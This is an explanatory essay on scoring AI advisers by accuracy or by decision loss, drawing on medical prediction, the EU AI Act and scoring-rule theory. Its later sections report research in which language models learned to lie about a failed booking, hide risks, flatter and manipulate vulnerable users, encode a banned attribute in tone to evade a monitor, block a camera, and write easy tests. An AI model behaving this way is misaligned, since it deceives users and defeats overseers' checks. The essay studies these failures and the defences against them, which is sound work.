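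Using language models to rate harm could save a lot of expert time. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses panels of models to score medical answers for harm. It also cites a study by Nasser in which different models barely agreed on absolute scores (a coefficient of 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). NOHARM's automatic grader, however, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Its task is easier, because doctors have already rated the harm of each action and the grader only has to check which actions a model recommended.

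## The argument for replacing accuracy, premise by premise

Tests that weight errors by harm still usually appear next to accuracy scores. A more radical proposal is to drop accuracy altogether for AI systems that advise on high-stakes actions, and to score them only by decision loss. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. When people act on a prediction, it matters only through the action it leads to.
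2. Evaluators know the decision and the cost of each mistake when they score the model.
3. They can measure decision loss with data they can afford.
4. The score stays valid when the decision problem changes.

The first premise is a claim about what matters. The other three are practical claims that may be true for a delivery company but false for a hospital.

### Many users and hidden faults

The first premise is hard to deny for one user with one decision, because a forecast that changes nobody's plans has no practical value. But a weather service publishes the same forecast for farmers, pilots and road crews. If it scored its forecasts by farmers' losses alone, it could miss errors that put planes at risk.

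A defender of decision loss could rightly reply that the service should, in principle, add up the losses of all its users. But the service doesn't know most of their costs, and adding up regret evenly over every possible cost threshold gives the Brier score. So for a forecaster with many unknown users, decision loss may reduce to an ordinary accuracy score.

Measuring accuracy also helps developers find faults. If a company's deliveries are late, the cause may be a bad traffic forecast, a solver that stops too early, or drivers who ignore the plan. Developers can't tell which from the total delay, but they can test the forecast separately by comparing predicted with actual travel times.

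Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumors, its net benefit at a threshold of 10% was 0.44. Giving everyone advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of about 0.43. From these two numbers, a surgeon can conclude that using the model is slightly better than giving everyone advanced surgery, but a developer can't tell how to improve the model.

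Other measures show more clearly what needed fixing. The model's AUC was 0.91, so it ranked patients well, but the women had 23% more malignant tumors than it predicted. Its probabilities were too low, and the obvious fix was to recalibrate it rather than look for new predictors.

When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model, every strictly proper score improved, but classification accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. Higher probabilities put more women above the threshold, which caught more of the malignant tumors but also led to more unnecessary advanced surgery. A developer who looked only at classification accuracy would have rejected the recalibrated model.

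None of this refutes the first premise, because the point of finding faults is to make better decisions later. But even if only decisions matter, it doesn't follow that evaluators should measure nothing else.

### Who sets the price of a mistake

ADNEX's usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumor treated with advanced surgery. When researchers discussed the threshold with clinicians from different countries, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. That range corresponds to accepting from 19 unnecessary operations down to 1.5, an almost 13-fold difference in how clinicians weigh unnecessary advanced surgery against failing to provide it for a malignant tumor. Van Calster and colleagues add that the right weight may depend on the patient's preferences and the healthcare system.

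Averaging people's judgments of how bad each error is doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, Rule A is better than Rule B for anyone who thinks a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose patients think a miss is 19 times as bad, while the hospital, which pays for unnecessary treatment, thinks it is 4 times as bad. The average is 11.5, which favors Rule A, even though Rule B is better by the hospital's judgment.

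The patients and the hospital could equally well state how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The patients would say 1/19 as bad, and the hospital 1/4. The average is about 0.15, which makes a miss 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm and favors Rule B. Both calculations give the two sides equal weight, but they favor different rules.

Decisions about detention are harder still, because the two kinds of error harm different people. A wrongly detained defendant loses their freedom and perhaps their job. If a judge wrongly releases someone, the victim of a new crime suffers much of the harm. Patients with different priorities can sometimes choose different treatments, but a single ruling affects both the defendant and the public. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) studied systems that use predictions to make decisions about individuals in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They report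 that for most uses there is no consensus on how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

The best reply is that using classification accuracy doesn't avoid this dispute, because accuracy weights both errors equally whether or not anyone agrees with that weighting. If a court or legislature states a different weight, people can at least challenge it. But this is a stronger argument for showing results for several weights, with a decision curve or a bounded-threshold score, than for using a single decision loss.

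Flores and colleagues also distinguish between knowing the threshold when choosing a model and knowing it when using the model. A surgeon may know what a patient wants on the day of the operation, but the hospital chose the model long before it knew who the patients would be.

Even when everyone agrees on how bad each kind of error is, the records may measure the wrong thing. Optum sells ImpactPro, a system that helps select patients for extra care. Wang and colleagues explain that it predicts healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. Patients with poor access to care can be very ill and still have low spending. An evaluator who measured decision loss in dollars would repeat the mistake, because leaving these patients out of the program would appear to do almost no harm.

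### Twenty disagreements in a thousand cases

Suppose two models lead to the same decision in 980 of 1,000 test cases. Any difference in their regret must come from the other 20. If model A makes the better decision in 13 of those and model B in 7, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.26, which means that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

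A clearer answer takes much more data. If A is really better in 65% of disagreements, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires about 85 disagreements. At 20 disagreements per 1,000 cases, that means about 4,250 test cases.

The noise can be worse when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the two models disagree about 20 patients, all of whom A would treat and B would not.

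| Ill patients among the 20 | Cost of A's mistakes, in false alarms | Cost of B's mistakes, in false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 18 | 38 |

When the models are judged by their decisions, one more or one fewer ill patient is enough to change which model looks better. The Brier score uses the models' probabilities in all 1,000 cases, so it will often detect a difference sooner. But that difference may be between probabilities that lead to the same decision.

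A noisy result can still be good enough to act on. Someone who must choose between the models and has no other reason to prefer either should pick A after a 13–7 split. If every possible true split was equally likely beforehand, there is now about a 90% chance that A is better. A company needs stronger evidence to tell a regulator that A is safer, and so does a hospital that would have to retrain its staff to switch. Medical statisticians haven't settled how to report this uncertainty. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals where possible, but make an exception for measures of clinical utility because of a recent debate about them.

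The third premise is therefore most plausible for frequent decisions whose outcomes are easy to record. A delivery company can record thousands of trips in a week, while a hospital may see few cases of a rare disease in a year. If treatment changes the outcome, the hospital's records also don't show what would have happened under the other decision.

### A new trip across the same grid

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a decision problem changes but the relationship between the data and the costs stays the same. They trained models to predict the cost of each road segment on a 5-by-5 grid. In training, every trip ran from one corner to the opposite one. They then used the same models to plan trips between the other two corners, reversing some of the one-way roads to make these trips possible.

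The table shows results for their most nonlinear costs, which the linear models could not represent. The methods PFYL and DBB perturb the costs they give to the solver. Regret is a percentage of the lowest possible cost.

| Training method | Squared error of predictions | Regret, original trip | Regret, new trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 4.59 | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| PEAR | 5.23 | 4.2% | 21.4% |
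| PFYL | 5.64 | 5.2% | 32.3% |
| DBB | 5.65 | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| SPO+ | 6.24 | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| LAVA | 7.89 | 6.2% | 123.4% |

Training on squared error led to the highest regret on the original trip and the lowest on the new one. Ranking the models by squared error gave almost the same order as ranking them by regret on the new trip, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation between regret on the original trip and regret on the new one was −0.26. Six methods are too few to establish a general rule, but in this case accuracy was a better guide to performance on the new trip than regret on the original trip was.

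This probably happens because decision-focused training estimates some costs badly. LAVA, for example, compares the best route only with its neighbors. If a road was never part of a competitive route in training, an error in its predicted cost did no harm, but the new trip may depend on that road.

The same reversal occurred when Lee and colleagues changed the rules for an investment portfolio. When the investor could not bet against stocks, training on squared error led to a regret of 90.8%, compared with 85.4% for PEAR. After they allowed the investor to bet up to 10% of the portfolio against any one stock, squared error had the lowest regret, at 120%, compared with 124% for PEAR. Squared error still had the lowest regret as they raised the limit to 100%.

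A third test had a different result. The models predicted the values of 100 items, and a solver chose which ones to pack into a limited space. In training, the space could hold half the items by weight. When Lee and colleagues cut this to 30%, squared error led to a regret of 4.3%, compared with 2.0% for SPO+ and 1.6% for PEAR. When they raised it to 90%, squared error did better than SPO+ (2.7% against 3.1%), though PEAR was still best at 1.2%. They suggest that this problem depends more on ranking the items than on predicting their exact values.

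These experiments compare ways of training models, while the fourth premise is about scoring them. A defender of decision loss could reply that an evaluator who has kept the predictions and the true costs can recalculate regret for the new trip. That works if the change is known in advance. If a bridge closes overnight, the planner has to use whichever model the company chose for the old routes.

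An evaluator can prepare for this by calculating regret for many plausible problems, such as other trips, closed roads or smaller budgets. But the evaluator then needs the true cost of every road, including roads that nobody took, and some idea of what might change.

Accuracy scores can also go out of date. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool tested in Wisconsin, trained it on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common in some places that use the tool as in the training data. Its risk thresholds are badly miscalibrated there, which puts too many people in jail. An accuracy score or a decision loss calculated from the original data would not show this problem, so evaluators need local data for both.

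### Medical guidance and European law

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures in their guidance for researchers who test medical prediction models. They checked whether each measure was proper, meaning that a wrong model can't be expected to beat the correct one. They also checked whether it clearly measured either statistical performance or the value of decisions, with errors weighted suitably. Seventeen measures met both requirements, and the F1 score met neither.

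They recommend reporting four things:

- AUC;
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted with actual frequencies;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition.

The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same recommendations. Its co-author Andrew Vickers helped invent net benefit, so even a leading advocate of decision-based evaluation supports reporting accuracy measures alongside net benefit. The paper also states that a good AUC and good calibration don't justify claiming that a model can aid decisions.

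Its authors acknowledge that it doesn't cover predictions of what would happen under different treatments, which is an important gap. The clinic that gave its stroke drug to the wrong patients could have reported all four items without discovering its mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want evaluations to focus on a model's effect on treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

The EU's AI Act is much less specific. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy." Providers must state the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't specify a metric or set a minimum. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure performance. The Act's introductory text, on the Commission's *Recital 74* page, says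 the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

A provider could therefore report net benefit as well as accuracy, and the reference to intended purpose is a good reason to do so. Replacing accuracy would be riskier, because a provider that reported only decision loss would have to persuade regulators that decision loss is an accuracy metric.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amended the AI Act, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now take effect in two stages:

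| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

The standards matter because regulators will presume that a system complies with the law if it follows them. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers may therefore have to choose their metrics before they know what the standards will require.

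### Decisions that should not rest on individual predictions

Some critics think changing the score isn't enough. Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including tools for setting bail, screening job applicants and investigating families for child maltreatment. They consider such a system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws.

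One of these flaws is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. Scoring predictions by the decisions they lead to could help with that, if the evaluator can estimate each decision's effects. Other flaws would remain, as an imaginary example from the paper shows. The state of West Dakota drops its minimum driving age and gives licenses to teenagers who pass a driving test and have a low predicted risk of an accident. It expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licenses, and at first the number of accidents falls.

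This policy would do well under a decision loss based on accidents and licenses. But wealth and neighborhood predict accidents, so the policy favors richer families, and some people move house to improve their children's scores. Parents can't plan because they don't know when a child will qualify. Teenagers who are refused get no explanation, so they can't appeal effectively.

An evaluator could try to include all of this in the loss, but would have to foresee it first. The right to challenge a decision is also hard to express as part of a loss. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud and wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data that the parents had no way to contest. The prime minister and cabinet later resigned. A lower average loss would not have given those parents a way to correct their records.

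A decision loss also compares only the actions listed as options. Suppose a judge can either detain defendants or release them, and a model leads to the better choice every time, so its regret is zero. The regret is still zero if sending reminders would get most defendants to court without detaining anyone, because reminders were not an option. Wang and colleagues similarly say that a focus on prediction in criminal justice draws attention away from alternatives to detention. The researchers who studied Wisconsin's dropout warnings likewise suggested helping whole schools instead of selecting students by score.

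The general argument has drawn good replies. Kleinberg and others have argued that many policy problems need only a prediction, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real case in which the best intervention was as obvious as carrying an umbrella. Johnson and Zhang defend prediction by arguing that traditional rules, such as income limits for benefits, are crude and that governments rarely test them. Wang and colleagues respond that governments could test their rules, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning.

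The eight case studies are inconclusive because Wang and colleagues chose systems with serious consequences and wide use, and had only partial evidence for some of the flaws. The studies also don't show that the systems do worse than the judges, recruiters and officials they assist or replace, who can also be biased and hard to challenge. But Wang and colleagues' argument makes that comparison necessary and puts the burden of proof on the developer. The argument doesn't apply to most of the route planning, battery trading and medicine allocation discussed earlier, where the predictions are about roads, prices and clinics.

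### Replacing accuracy or reporting both

Reporting both kinds of score usually takes almost no extra work, because anyone who has the predictions and true costs needed to calculate regret can also calculate squared error from them. The main benefits of replacing accuracy entirely are that it saves space and avoids the risk of confusing readers with two rankings.

Squared error can also be useful when two methods nearly tie on regret. On Lee and colleagues' original trip, PEAR and SPO+ had nearly equal regret, at 4.2% and 4.4%, but PEAR had the lower squared error. An evaluator who used squared error to break the tie would have chosen PEAR, which had half as much regret as SPO+ on the new trip. Breaking ties this way doesn't always work. In the packing problem, PFYL and DBB nearly tied on regret, and DBB had the lower squared error, but DBB then did better than PFYL only when the space shrank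 and did worse when it grew.

Using two scores does give developers more room to report whichever one makes their model look better. Evaluators can prevent this by stating beforehand which score they will use to choose a model and what the other is for. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing study protocols in advance for a similar reason.

Replacing accuracy entirely is easiest to defend for, say, a delivery company that solves the same routing problem every day, judges routes by how many minutes they take, and records the travel time on every road. Even this company could use squared error to find a broken traffic sensor on a road its vans don't currently use, before a closure elsewhere diverts them onto it.

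## What an adviser learns when it is rewarded for consequences

Training a model on a score changes the model in whatever way raises the score. This does no harm if the model can raise its score only by giving better advice, as when a delivery company trains a model on last year's travel times, which no forecast can change. But if a developer trains an adviser on what happens after people hear its advice, the adviser can also raise its score by influencing people or events. Accuracy scores and decision-based scores both have this problem.

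### Accuracy can reward bad advice

Suppose a client has to choose between two projects. Project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 5% chance. An adviser who knows these odds gives a forecast for each, and the client picks the project with the higher forecast. Only the chosen project goes ahead, so the client can score only that forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Client's choice | Expected Brier score | Chance of success |
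| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (honest) | 5% | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| 1% (dishonest) | 5% | B | 0.0475 | 5% |

Lying about A improves the adviser's expected Brier score, cutting it by four fifths, but leaves the client with B, a project that almost always fails. The score improves because B's failure is easy to forecast. A never goes ahead, so nobody can expose the lie. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but such rules guarantee honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect what happens.

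Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that no scoring rule can fully prevent it if the client always takes the option that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains.

The problem also affects decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option before the client chooses one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the true chances are 70% for A and 80% for B. The market pays traders for improving a forecast, but only if it is the forecast for the developer who gets hired. An honest trader earns nothing, because the manager hires B and the forecast for B was already right. But if the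 trader corrects A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the trader can collect the payment for the correction.

### Random choices and rival forecasters

Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the client to choose partly at random. Suppose the client takes the better-looking project 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, and divides each score by the chance of taking that project. An honest adviser's expected score is then

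$$0.9\times\frac{0.24}{0.9}+0.1\times\frac{0.0475}{0.1}=0.2875,$$

and it would be the same if the client favored B. The adviser therefore gains nothing by changing the client's choice. Claiming that A has a 1% chance now raises the expected score to about 0.64, because the client still sometimes takes A and finds out. Dividing by the chance of each choice is the same correction that inverse-probability weighting makes to medical records.

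The client keeps the adviser honest by taking B one time in ten, which lowers the overall chance of success from 60% to 54.5%. Taking B only one time in a thousand would nearly eliminate that loss, but the client would then have to multiply the score by a thousand whenever it took B. Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, and that the client's worst possible payout grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Some options are also too harmful to choose at random, even rarely, such as giving a patient a drug that the doctor expects to be fatal.

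Hudson proposes instead using two advisers and scoring each one by how much more accurate it is than the other. Suppose both advisers claim that A has a 1% chance. The client picks B, and both advisers score zero because their forecasts for B are equally good. But either one could do better by telling the truth about A. If the client judges each project by the more favorable forecast, it then picks A, and the honest adviser beats the other by about 0.35 on average. Steering the client towards a project that is easy to forecast no longer helps, since it makes the other adviser's task easier too.

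Hudson proves that if both forecasters know the true probabilities, the client gets the best option whenever neither forecaster could gain by changing its report. Hudson also trained models in a simulation with eight possible actions, using a method that accounted for their influence on the client. With an ordinary accuracy score, forecasts became more accurate for the actions the client took but less accurate across all actions, and the client's results stopped improving. When the forecasters competed, accuracy and the client's results both kept rising. Real advisers often have different information, which the proof doesn't cover, but the method still worked when the simulated forecasters disagreed somewhat.

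### Paying for results

A client who mainly wants good recommendations could pay an adviser for results instead of accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* works out which payments make an adviser recommend the best action when the client always follows the recommendation. It proves that every such scheme amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's success.

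For example, the client could sell shares that each pay $1 if the chosen project succeeds. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An adviser who recommends A keeps buying until a share costs more than the 60 cents it is worth, buying 60 shares for $18.30. The shares pay $36 on average, for an expected profit of $17.70. An adviser who recommends B would buy five shares and expect a profit of 10 cents. The adviser therefore recommends A, and the client can infer A's chance of success from the number of shares bought.

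These payments can reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but they can't strictly reward honesty about anything else, such as how widely the results might vary. Rewarding the adviser for getting the spread right would again favor predictable projects. With several advisers, the client must also stop them from betting against the project, since anyone who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad one.

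The client must still put a value on every outcome, which is often the hardest part. The proof also assumes that the adviser affects the result only through its recommendation. A real adviser might also make the shares pay by helping the project succeed, which the client would welcome, or by hiding a defect from the inspector who decides whether the project succeeded. If the payment depends on how satisfied the client is, the adviser could gain by lowering the client's expectations. Hudson warns that this kind of reward can fail if outcomes change what clients value or their ability to report honestly.

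None of this arises when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision. For such cases, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score based on how good the recommended action was, given the outcome that occurred, whether or not the client followed the advice. For example, advice to carry an umbrella can be scored by whether it rained, so the adviser gains nothing by persuading anyone to follow it.

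### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers can rarely observe how a user's decision turned out, but they can easily collect ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on such ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

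In one test, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

In another test, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Of the tests, this comes closest to rewarding an adviser for the results of a decision. The measured results improved, but they didn't include the long-term harm. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that all users would respond this way.

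In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior even when only 2% of users rewarded it for doing so. It targeted users whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent and treated everyone else properly, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

Two obvious fixes had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training.

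Flattery has also been a problem in real products. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, notes that OpenAI rolled back updates that had made its models too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. Training on human preferences makes a model agree with users more when agreeable answers are more common among its highly rated answers than among all its answers. For example, if a model agrees with a mistaken user in half its answers but in 70% of the highly rated ones, training it towards high ratings makes it agree more.

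### Approval before the results are known

An adviser can't gain by influencing results if its reward is fixed before the results are known. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, rewards a step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer judges it will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the step led to.

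One experiment used invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same income and expenses more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. With MONA, the reward for writing the summary came only from the monitor, so the model got no reward for hints that would help its later decision. It stopped using nationality and did about as well as possible without it.

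The overseer's independence from results mattered a great deal. When Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the rewriting step by passing the text to a separate, unchanging model and checking that model's loan decision, the hidden hints came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated another of the experiments, a simple computer game in which a player can block a camera to score twice. The player cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA, but the MONA result relied on perfect approval.

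MONA removes the reward for setting up a later result, but an adviser can still gain by making a single answer sound good to an imperfect overseer, so the method doesn't prevent flattery. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and others that takes nearly the opposite approach, showing raters the simulated results of advice before they rate it. This could expose advice that sounds good but turns out badly, but it also again rewards the adviser for influencing results.

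MONA may also make advice less useful. An overseer won't approve a brilliant plan that looks like a mistake, so training won't teach the model to propose it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for 2025 systems. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding a forecaster only when nobody sees its forecast. Most of the time, people read the forecast and the forecaster gets no reward. Occasionally, a program hides the forecast and scores it automatically once the outcome is known. A forecast can't influence people who never read it, so the forecaster can earn a reward only by being accurate. They call this forecaster a counterfactual oracle because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

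A forecast of what would happen if no forecast were published may not be what people want to know. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast company profits. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would make 10 with no forecast, the trained network predicts 10, but publishing this raises the profit to 13. Publishing a forecast of 17.5 would have made the profit 17.5, so that forecast would have been correct.

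A forecast meant as a warning is more useful if it leaves out its own effect on what people do. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that don't come true because people act on them. Officials can use a forecast of how many people a flood would kill without a warning to see what is at stake if they don't evacuate.

The method has practical limits too. If the program hides one forecast in a hundred, the forecaster needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. Someone must also carry out the action the forecast is about when that forecast is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment will work is informative only if people then test the treatment. In the two-project example, a client who always chooses A when given no advice would never test a forecast for B.

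When people do read the forecasts, there is a limit to how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that for a yes/no forecast with a Brier score, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the earlier coin example, each extra point in the forecast raised the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The best-scoring forecast was 83.3%, which is 33.3 points from 50%, so the limit is $0.2\times33.3$, or about 6.7 points, exactly the gap between the forecast and the 76.7% chance it produced.

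For yes/no questions, other scoring rules can make this error arbitrarily small, but only by making accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. A model trained with such a rule might forecast badly at probabilities where accuracy has little effect on its score. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

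Even an honest forecast can do harm. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would each be accurate once published. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so it doesn't favor the forecast that makes a run less likely. Repeatedly retraining the forecaster on the latest outcomes, as if its forecasts didn't affect them, removes the reward for influencing outcomes but doesn't ensure a good result. By the example's formula, retraining from a first forecast of 50% ends at 10%, while starting from 70% ends at 90%.

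### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, whose 1997 system learned to trade by maximizing profit, now proposes keeping rewards for consequences out of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a system whose predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, according to what happened after people used its answers.

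The data also separate facts from claims. If a company says its product is safe, the data record that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. This is meant to stop the predictor from learning to repeat what people say or want to hear.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of publishing its own answers. Separate code, which people can inspect, determines how the forecasts are used and blocks an answer or action if the predicted risk of harm is too high. If several forecasts would each come true once published, as in the bank example, this code selects one by stated criteria. Predict-then-optimize similarly separates prediction from decision.

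Keeping consequences out of training may not be enough. Hudson warns that a model trained only on past data could still learn to seek good scores in general, and start influencing outcomes once it is in use. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such predictors are rare. They prove that, under their assumptions,

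$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because few predictors would happen to make the coordinated errors that serious harm requires. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. These are plausibility arguments, not measurements. The researchers also haven't given a complete algorithm for separating facts from claims. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

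### Measuring results without training on them

The experiments with language models give reason for caution about training on consequences, but they also show why evaluators should measure consequences. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, the model increased its reward by learning to write tests that were easy to pass. The researchers discovered that the programs were bad by running better tests that they had kept out of training. If they had also trained on those tests, the model could have learned to exploit any flaws in them, and the researchers would have had no independent check.

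A hospital can compare patient outcomes in a randomized trial of an AI adviser without using those outcomes to reward the model. It can still record the outcomes as facts for a later model to learn from. Bengio and colleagues allow this because learning that a drug prevented strokes is different from rewarding the version of a model whose advice was followed by better results.

Choosing between deployed models by their results can amount to training on those results if it is done repeatedly. If a hospital compares two advisers once and keeps the one whose patients did better, manipulation has little opportunity to develop. But a company that tests a new version every week and always keeps the one with the happiest users is in effect training on user satisfaction, even if its training algorithm never uses a rating. To check whether users are better off, the company would need a separate measure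 that it doesn't use to choose versions.
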